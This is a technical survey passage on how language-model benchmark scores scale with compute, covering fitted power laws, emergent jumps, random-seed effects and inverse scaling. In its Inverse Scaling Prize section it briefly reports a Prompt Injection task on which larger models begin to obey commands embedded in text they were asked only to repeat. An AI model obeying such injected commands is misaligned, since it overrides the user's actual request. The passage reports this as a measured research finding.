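Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that benchmark scores are more predictable than this. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with 48 compute budgets and five ratios of tokens to parameters. They used about 40 model sizes, from 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters, which is more than in either of the dense grids for loss, but with fewer runs at each size. All the models have the same proportions, with a width of 128 times the number of layers.

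Their formula applies to accuracy after a correction for guessing. If Q_raw is the measured accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of a model that guesses, the corrected accuracy is

Q = (Q_raw − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

A score of 62.5% on a test where guessing gives 25% becomes 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect. For some benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance level from ten tiny models, because it can differ from one divided by the number of choices. On ARC-Easy it was 29%. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they then propose

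−log Q = A / C^α

where C is compute, and each benchmark has its own A and α. The power law is in the negative logarithm of accuracy. A plain power law in accuracy itself would rise fastest at the start and flatten from then on, whereas the scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag first accelerated and then levelled off. The logarithm gives the curve this S shape.

Since the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, −log Q is also a power law in model size, with twice the exponent.

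Suppose a family has a corrected accuracy of 0.30 at 10^20 operations and 0.50 at 10^21. The negative natural logarithms of these accuracies are 1.204 and 0.693. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.576, so α is 0.24. Another tenfold increase in compute brings it to 0.399, which gives a predicted accuracy of e^(−0.399), or 0.67. The table extends the same curve in both directions and adds the raw score for a test with a chance level of 25%.

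| Compute | −log Q | Corrected accuracy | Gain from ten times the compute | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.09 | 0.12 | | 34% |
| 10^20 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 48% |
| 10^21 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 63% |
| 10^22 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 75% |
| 10^23 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 85% |

A straight line through the accuracies at 10^20 and 10^21 would predict 0.70 at 10^22 and 0.90 at 10^23. Under the Apple formula, accuracy rises fastest against the logarithm of compute when Q is 1/e (about 0.37), and more slowly above that.

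The indirect route can lead to exactly the same curve. At a fixed ratio, Gadre and colleagues' loss is E + λC^(−η), where λ and η are constants. Putting this into their error formula gives

accuracy = (1 − ε) + k e^(−γE) × exp(−γλ C^(−η))

If 1 − ε equals the chance level and the highest possible accuracy is 1, this is the Apple formula with A = γλ and α = η. The direct formula has fewer constants to estimate because it fixes the lowest accuracy at chance and the highest at 1. The disagreement over how predictable benchmarks are must therefore come mainly from the models, the tasks and how researchers judged the fit.

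### How well the direct formula predicts larger models

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the results of models that used up to 6.7 times more compute. They compared the simple power law with a more flexible curve that has six constants, Caballero and colleagues' broken power law with a single break. The table gives the average relative error on the larger models, in percent.

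| Benchmark | What it tests | Simple power law | One break |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Science questions | **2.37** | 7.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | **1.30** | 2.86 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.55 | **0.49** |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.86 | **1.06** |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a text | 3.74 | **2.15** |
| Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | **1.64** | 4.93 |
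| WebQS | Factual questions | 7.28 | **1.46** |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | **6.17** | 10.13 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 3.45 | **0.58** |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | **9.67** | 13.90 |
| HumanEval | Programming | **5.11** | 8.29 |
| LBPP | Harder programming | 13.43 | **6.70** |
| Average | | **4.72** | 4.96 |

Each formula was more accurate than the other on six benchmarks. The simple law had a mean absolute error of 2.0 percentage points, and the broken law 2.5. The broken law's four extra constants therefore did not improve its predictions overall, even though they allow a closer fit to the smaller models. Both formulas did poorly on GSM8K. The extrapolation was fairly short, because 6.7 times the compute means a model only 2.6 times larger when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

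The simple law assumes that a large enough model would answer every question correctly. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, so their true ceiling is lower. Krajewski and colleagues therefore also estimated the ceiling as part of the fit, and got 0.90 for PIQA, 0.91 for HellaSwag and 0.95 for LAMBADA, three of the benchmarks on which the broken curve had been more accurate. The simple law's errors on them fell to 0.30%, 0.99% and 2.27%. Some of this improvement may be due to a different fitting procedure, since the error on LBPP also fell by half although its estimated ceiling stayed at 1. The estimated ceiling for WebQS was implausibly low, at 0.51, probably because no model in the fit scored high enough to reveal the true one.

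In a separate comparison, the direct formulas predicted the accuracy of larger models better than two indirect methods that predicted loss first. The average error was 1.96% for the simple law and 2.71% for the broken one, but 6.35% to 6.67% for the indirect methods. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. Their indirect methods converted loss to accuracy with a straight line or a logistic curve, which is another S-shaped formula. They did not test the exponential formula that Gadre and colleagues used, so the comparison does not rule out indirect methods in general.

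They also fitted a version with separate terms for size and data:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Its average error was 6.4% on runs outside the fit, which used either more compute or 160 tokens per parameter. Even within one family of models, the exponent for model size varied by benchmark, from 0.34 on WebQS to 0.82 on GSM8K. Doubling the model size would therefore multiply the first term by 0.79 on WebQS and by 0.57 on GSM8K.

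### Why the two studies disagree

Krajewski and colleagues held the training recipe, the data mixture and, for their main formula, the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. The runs behind the 46-task analysis differ in training text and range from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They also stop at a smaller scale. Gadre and colleagues' largest models used about 5.7 × 10^21 operations, which is within the range that Krajewski and colleagues used only for fitting.

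The choice of tasks also matters. The 12 Apple benchmarks are popular, and models of this scale improve steadily on them. The 46 tasks include several from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual problems such as completing sequences of brackets. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that scores on mixed collections of this kind can move in steps or reverse. Neither set is a random sample of what people want models to do, so the results of 18 out of 46 and 12 out of 12 can't be used to estimate how often scaling is predictable in general.

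The most important difference may be how scores near chance are treated. When fitting the simple law, Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance. This is statistically sound because small sampling errors near chance produce large changes in −log Q. On a test of 1,000 questions with four choices each, a model with a true accuracy of 28% will typically score between 26.6% and 29.4%. After correction for guessing, Q ranges from 0.02 to 0.06, and −log Q from about 3.9 down to 2.8. If a model scores below chance, Q is negative and its logarithm is undefined.

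Removing these runs also removes the evidence for several of the irregular classes. A task looks trendless if every model scores near chance, and looks like a breakthrough if only the largest models score above chance. The formula describes how a score grows once it is above chance, but cannot predict when it will rise if all the available models still score near chance. LBPP comes closest to this situation, with scores so low that the team reduced the cut-off to two points, and it had the largest relative error under the simple law.

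Whether a task's scores follow a predictable trend can depend on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, without the added code and mathematics. Across 44 compute budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, the formula still fitted the eight tasks on which models rose more than ten points above chance. On mathematics and programming, the models stayed at chance. GSM8K would therefore count as predictable in the first family and trendless in the second, even though both had the same design and similar sizes.

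Their results are good evidence that the power law in log accuracy holds when many model sizes are measured, provided the training recipe is constant and the models score clearly above chance. It may not hold for a new task or another developer's model family, so Lourie and colleagues' advice to plot the data and check the fit first still applies in those cases.

### Tasks with written answers

Most of the benchmarks so far ask a model to choose or complete an answer. In a generative task, the model writes a full solution and a program checks the result. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks in Pythia, a family of eight models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They chose Pythia because it was, to their knowledge, the only public family with many sizes, many checkpoints and known token counts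 over a wide range of compute. They tested the models on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, and fitted

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A / C^α

with separate constants for each k. On GSM8K, the exponent rose from about 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000 attempts, and the floor, E, fell from about 2 to zero. On MATH the exponent reached 0.58, but a floor of 0.45 remained even with 10,000 attempts. The same models on the same problems can thus have an exponent three times larger because of a choice in the scoring.

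The floor of 2 for one attempt means that Pythia's pass rate could never exceed e^(−2), or 14%, however much compute went into training. Krajewski and colleagues report errors on GSM8K that correspond to accuracies of about 58% for their larger models, whose training data included a large set of worked mathematics. If Pythia's floor is real, it is specific to Pythia and its training data, so it may reveal little about what other models can achieve.

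To test forecasts, Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicted the performance of the fully trained 12B model. The forecasts became useful once the fit included a checkpoint with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in −log(pass-at-k) then levelled off at around 10% for 1 and 100 attempts. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a checkpoint with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. When the fit used only checkpoints with less compute than this, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

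A formula with separate terms for model size and data fit the checkpoints more closely but did not clearly improve forecasts for the 12B model. A third formula used the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, a correct worked answer supplied with the benchmark. On GSM8K, its constants barely changed even when the fit included only checkpoints with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, they were this stable only up to a gap of about 100 times. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute. The formula also needs the probability measured on the target model, so forecasting a model that does not exist yet would require another formula to predict that probability first.

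Forecasts across larger gaps in compute have sometimes succeeded. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The average trend was smooth, although performance on some individual problems worsened with scale.

### Better predictors than average loss

Reference solutions are useful because they let researchers measure how well a model predicts text that matters for the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by feeding an expert's solution through a model and recording statistics at each token, such as how uncertain the model is and whether the expert's token is among its top choices. Ten such statistics, each averaged with eight different weightings, give 80 proxy metrics. The model doesn't need to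 write an answer, so the method takes little compute and works even on problems the model cannot yet solve.

They tried to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks. The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is no better than random. Patel and colleagues chose or trained each predictor on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two:

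| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Combination of three proxy metrics | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The low figure for loss is strong evidence that no single curve relates loss to reasoning ability across all families, but much weaker evidence about trends within a family. The 18 models had also received different kinds of training after pretraining, which makes this a harder test of loss as a predictor than Gadre and colleagues' experiments with pretrained models.

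In another experiment, Patel and colleagues tracked models during training and found that the proxy metrics followed smooth power laws. Predicting accuracy at 18 times the compute from these metrics gave roughly half the error of existing methods. A power law may therefore hold for a well-chosen intermediate quantity even when the final score is too noisy or too close to chance to show one.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu. The network learned from 9,504 records of how accuracy on 66 tasks changed during 144 DataDecide training runs. For a new run, it takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the rest.

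NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss. A version of the network that used only past accuracies still beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten main benchmarks. The errors of the fixed formulas were about four times larger on Pythia and on a model with a different kind of architecture than on new runs of the kind used to fit them.

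These results support Lourie and colleagues' conclusion that average loss leaves out much of what determines a benchmark score. But NeuNeu predicts the rest of a training run that has already begun, while a scaling law for model size has to predict a larger model's performance before anyone trains it. Accuracy on the first problem does not show how well the network would do on the second. NeuNeu also provides no exponent to compare between model families.

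## Sudden jumps: scoring rules, thresholds and random seeds

Some scores stay near chance across the smaller models of a family and then rise abruptly at the next size, as in the tasks that Lourie and colleagues class as breakthroughs. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that no one could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, the score of Google's PaLM jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, with no model in between.

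A jump like this can come from the scoring rule, from a threshold in pretraining loss, or from chance differences between training runs. The scoring rule can produce a jump even if the underlying trend is an exact power law.

### When every token has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer follows a power law, (c/N)^α. The model then gets a token right with probability exp(−(c/N)^α). If the answer has L tokens and only a perfect answer counts, the chance of success is that probability multiplied by itself L times:

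accuracy = exp(−L (c/N)^α)

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false but close enough to reproduce the published curves. With ten tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | −log of whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
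| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The last column roughly halves at each step, even though the middle column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly. If each model were ten times larger than the one before, that halving would be a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. For an answer of length L, −log accuracy = L (c/N)^α, which is the form that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. A longer answer therefore raises the constant but doesn't change the exponent. A jump of this kind is not evidence against a power law.

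A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 1.3% would score zero on about half of all 50-question tests, and would then appear to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model was above chance under the original all-or-nothing score. They also produced jumps deliberately in small image classifiers whose accuracy rose smoothly, by counting a success only when a network classified a whole group of images correctly. The effect was strongest when they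 plotted few model sizes.

Measuring more sizes helps because a steep curve looks like a step when no model falls on the steep part. The four GPT-3 models in the arithmetic test included no size between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues point out that with about five models across many orders of magnitude, a smooth S-shaped curve can appear discontinuous. When they plotted many more models on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, the curves were smooth. But their models come from many families, so the result does not show whether many sizes of a single family would also form a smooth curve.

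### Jumps that survive a change of score

Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only GPT-3's arithmetic and some of LaMDA's tasks, so the figure does not show how many of the jumps would vanish under a different score. They also say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

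A smoother score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For LaMDA, the replacement was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options. Lower is better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give an example with four options that are equally often correct. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress.

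The probability of the correct answer has a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues found that it rose steadily on six BIG-bench tasks while accuracy stayed near chance, and took this as a sign that accuracy can hide progress. But a model that learns what answers generally look like will give more probability to the wrong options too. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance also has problems. On a word-unscrambling task, it barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only loosely related to the share of exact answers.

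The scoring rule is a convincing explanation for sudden jumps on tasks such as arithmetic, where partial credit measures partial success. It is a weaker explanation for multiple-choice questions, because gains on a smoother score may only reflect better-calibrated guesses.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues instead looked for jumps as loss fell. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), all three models scored at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on no more than 500 billion tokens,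 stayed close to chance on those four.

Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct option, or with the Brier score compared with its random-guessing level, did not remove the bend on MMLU and C-Eval. The bend also came at nearly the same loss for all three model sizes, which is hard to explain if size itself produces the ability.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If all members of a family train on the same amount of data, loss follows E + A N^(−α), and it falls below a threshold η once N exceeds

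(A / (η − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the loss is 1.8 + 0.5 N^(−0.3), with N in billions of parameters, and the threshold is 2.2. The ability then appears at 2.1 billion parameters. If a second family trains on more data, which lowers its loss by 0.1 at every size, the ability appears at 1 billion. The second family needs about half as many parameters, even though both families have the same loss threshold and exponent. Large differences also occur between real models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62B PaLM scored above chance while the 175B GPT-3 did not, although the two also differ in design and in the kind of data.

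The formula forecasts poorly because small errors in the threshold cause large errors in the predicted model size. In the example, changing the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 would move the jump from 2.1 billion to 5.5 billion parameters. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on the same text, tokenized the same way.

A threshold is a bigger problem for the power law than a scoring rule is, because the score is flat on one side of the threshold and rises on the other, and no single power law describes both parts. A power law may still describe the rising part, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted only that part when they dropped runs near chance. Measuring many closely spaced model sizes can locate the bend if some sizes fall on each side of it.

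### Two clusters at one size

Both explanations attribute a model's score to its size and data, but training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, sets the parameters' initial values and usually the order of the training text. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same model with many different seeds and found that the results often fell into two separate groups, one successful and one not.

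| Task | Sizes | Runs per size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 7 widths and 8 depths | 200 | Two clusters at many sizes |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on up to 30 | 8 widths and 5 depths | 250 | Two clusters; the average falls and then rises with width |
| MMLU after partial retraining | Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 1.5B | 80 (an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B model) | Two clusters at 0.5B; all near or above the guessing level at 1.5B |
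| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | One cluster near 70% at 3 layers; mostly 100% but sometimes 0% at 6 |

On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, as in a published plot of an emergent ability. The average over all 200 runs rose more gradually, as did the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score within that group. A jump in a plot with one run per size therefore meant that one run had landed in the low cluster and the next in the high one.

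The one real break came at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to add longer numbers well, but from three layers up, some runs formed a high-scoring cluster. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

They also drew the usual scaling curve, using the same seed number at every size. On the counting task, one seed gave an abrupt jump and another a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings. Reusing a seed number does not make the models comparable, because the initial values it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

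The clusters persisted under continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. When Zhao and colleagues scored addition by the highest loss on any token of the answer, the runs still fell into two groups. The clusters also remained when they scored MMLU by the model's loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The language models' ordinary training loss formed one smooth peak, so runs with similar training loss can perform very differently on a task.

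Chance can also make a larger model look worse. In the question-forming task, a model can learn either the correct grammatical rule or a word-order shortcut that scores 0% on the test. With three layers, most runs followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. With six, nearly every run followed one or the other. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore see accuracy rise from about 70% to 100% or fall to 0%. In the counting task, the average across seeds fell over some widths, so more seeds would not have removed the dip. Comparing the seeds showed that fewer runs succeeded at those widths, although the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

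Most of these models are tiny, and the tasks are artificial. The MMLU experiment used real language models, but Zhao and colleagues started with pretrained ones. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The low cluster consisted largely of models that had failed to relearn the multiple-choice format. The experiment shows that relearning a skill can depend on chance in a 0.5B model, but it does not show the same for ordinary pretraining.

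### Many seeds in ordinary language models

The best evidence from ordinary pretraining covers five sizes of Pythia. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten seeds per size including the original. On the four benchmarks where the models beat chance, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, and larger models did better. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and their loss had spiked during training. If a developer had released one of those two runs as the only 410M model, the family's curve would have ended with an unusual point.

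Models with similar accuracy can give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual choices of models that differed only in seed and found agreement of only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same 50 runs and found more variation on narrower skills. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues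 copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. A failed run may therefore not have learned the pattern yet, and might have succeeded with longer training.

Their main tests used a single example per task, which makes the results much more sensitive to chance than a benchmark average. This probably explains most of the contrast with the stable accuracies in *PolyPythias*. A benchmark with hundreds of questions draws on many skills, so chance variation in each skill tends to average out, much as many abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve.

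Other experiments fit this pattern:

| Source | Models | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) | Five at 300M | Standard deviation of 0.008 in loss |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) | Three at 3B | Benchmark average of 54.0 to 54.5 |
| *Physics of Language Models* (2025) | Eight at 1.3B | Large on several benchmarks, small on HellaSwag and perplexity |

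Seed noise is therefore a minor problem for a power law fitted to loss, and usually for one fitted to an average over many tasks, but it is serious for a single narrow task, especially near the size at which models begin to learn it.

### What more sizes can settle, and what needs more seeds

Developers usually train each size of a released family once. Suppose each run scores either 80% or 5% on a task, and the chance of scoring 80% at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs then rises in a straight line from 12.5% to 72.5%. A family with one run per size can't show that line, because each of its models scores either 5% or 80%. About 57% of such families would show a single jump from 5% to 80%, and 41% would include a model that scored 5% even though a smaller one scored 80%. The rest would score the same at every size.

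More sizes would help to expose this. With 30 closely spaced sizes instead of five, the scores would alternate between 5% and 80% through the middle of the range, and two bands of points would be visible. The three explanations also predict different results from different checks:

| Cause of the jump | Same models, smoother score | Score plotted against loss | Same size, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
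| Scoring rule | Gradual rise | Steep but continuous | Similar scores |
| Loss threshold | Bend remains | All sizes bend at the same loss | Similar scores |
| Chance between runs | Two clusters remain | Equal loss, different scores | Some runs succeed, others fail |

The loss-threshold result and the two-cluster result partly conflict. If pretraining loss determines the score, as Du and colleagues found, runs with equal loss should not split into groups. But their curves for the four threshold tasks come from three long runs, one per size. The agreement between those runs suggests that chance had little effect for large models and broad exams, though three runs are too few to rule chance out.

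Even when many model sizes are measured, an isolated low score could be due to either the model's size or its particular training run. A 7B model might be weak because of something in its design or because its seed was unlucky. Distinguishing these requires retraining the 7B model with different seeds, not just testing its neighbours at 6B and 8B. A few seeds are enough to reveal two clusters of scores when both are common, but not to estimate precisely how often runs fall into each. If half of all runs succeed, the success rate estimated from ten seeds has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Ten successes out of ten, as in Pythia's larger models, are still compatible with a true rate of about 75%.

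Retraining is possible at moderate sizes with enough compute. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten 7B models that differed only in their initial weights, on 210 billion tokens each. Together, the ten runs took as much compute as training one 7B model on 2.1 trillion tokens, but they cover only one model size.

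## Trends that reverse as models grow

One low score in a family may come from a single unusual training run, but that is a less likely explanation for a reversal that spans several sizes and appears in several families. A power law cannot describe such a reversal. The best-known examples come from a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Many of those trends reversed again when researchers tested even larger models.

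### How two smooth terms make a curve turn

A trend can change direction even if nothing abrupt happens at any size. It only has to be the sum of one part that shrinks with size and another that grows. Suppose the error is

y = 0.5 N^(−0.5) + 0.05 N^(0.4)

Each term is a power law, and four sizes give these errors:

| Size N | Shrinking term | Growing term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
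| 4 | 0.250 | 0.087 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.152 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.264 | 0.33 |

Error falls across the first three sizes. A plain power law fitted to them has an R² of 0.94 and predicts an error of 0.19 at size 64. A power law with a floor passes exactly through all three points and predicts 0.26. Both predictions are too low because neither curve can turn upward.

To show the reversal clearly, a family needs sizes well beyond the turn, because extra sizes near it don't help much. The curve is lowest at a size of about 16.5, and the errors at 8, 16 and 32 are 0.292, 0.277 and 0.288. The rise from 16 to 32 is only 4%, about as large as the differences in loss that Choshen and colleagues found between training runs.

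Researchers usually name these shapes after performance rather than error. Inverse scaling means performance falls as models grow. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then recovers, and in inverted-U scaling, it rises and then falls. In the curve above, error falls and then rises, so it is an example of inverted-U scaling.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entry included at least 300 test questions and results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000. No entry met the criteria for the larger prizes, and many tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

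Searching through enough questions can turn up some on which a few models get steadily worse by chance, so the organisers also tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, because a test with wrong answer keys would also show inverse scaling. These people agreed with the answer keys at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

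| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: the model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462 |
| Unwanted imitation: the model copies errors common in its training text | Modus Tollens | Judge a valid argument of a kind that people often get wrong |
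| Distractor task: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Answer a question that contains the word "not" |
| Spurious few-shot: the worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost |

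On most of these tasks, scores fell with scale in most model families, but not all. On Repetitive Algebra, scores fell for GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's models but rose for Google's PaLM. On Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, scores fell more steeply in some families further trained to follow instructions.

In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command. Performance followed an inverted U in every family, with the loss on the correct continuation falling until training compute reached about 10^21 operations and then rising. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models cannot yet do the basic task, while the largest begin to follow the injected command. The loss can also rise if a model merely becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

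Few of the families had many closely spaced model sizes. The contest used seven Anthropic models, each about three to five times larger than the last and all trained on 400 billion tokens. Gopher had six sizes, but none between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. GPT-3 and Chinchilla had four each, and the Chinchilla models differed in training data, from 199 billion to 1.34 trillion tokens. McKenzie and colleagues plotted scores against compute rather than size, but warn that this can still mislead when families use different ratios of model size to training data.

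### Larger models and the return of the trend

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four PaLM models on the same tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where the score is a loss and lower is better.

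| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
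| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Scores on Sig Figs, a test of rounding to significant figures, behave much like the two-term curve. They fall steadily across the three smallest models, but the largest model scores highest. Extrapolating from the models up to 62 billion parameters would have predicted a further drop.

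The evidence for the U-shaped trends is weaker than their labels imply. The largest model outscores the 1B model only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. The 1B model was also trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the first change in each row reflects a large increase in data as well as in size. With only four sizes, one model can determine the shape of a trend. Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction would all show steady improvement if the 1B model were excluded.

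A single mistake can also change whether a trend counts as U-shaped. Wei and colleagues report that they accidentally swapped the 62B scores for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect in an early version, so they counted one U-shaped task too few. With the scores swapped, the NeQA row would read 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0, which is not U-shaped.

The drop on Modus Tollens from 100% to 0% is probably weak evidence about the models' logical ability. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "No" scores 0%. McKenzie and colleagues think this imbalance explains why most scores on the task are close to 0% or 100%.

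Both groups propose distractor tasks as a reason for the U. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, so they guess. Medium models do the easier task and get the real one wrong. Large models do the real task. For a question with two options, let d be the chance that a model can do the distractor task and t the chance that it does the real one. If it always gives the distractor's answer when it can do only that task, and guesses when it can do neither, then

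accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

| Model | d | t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81% |

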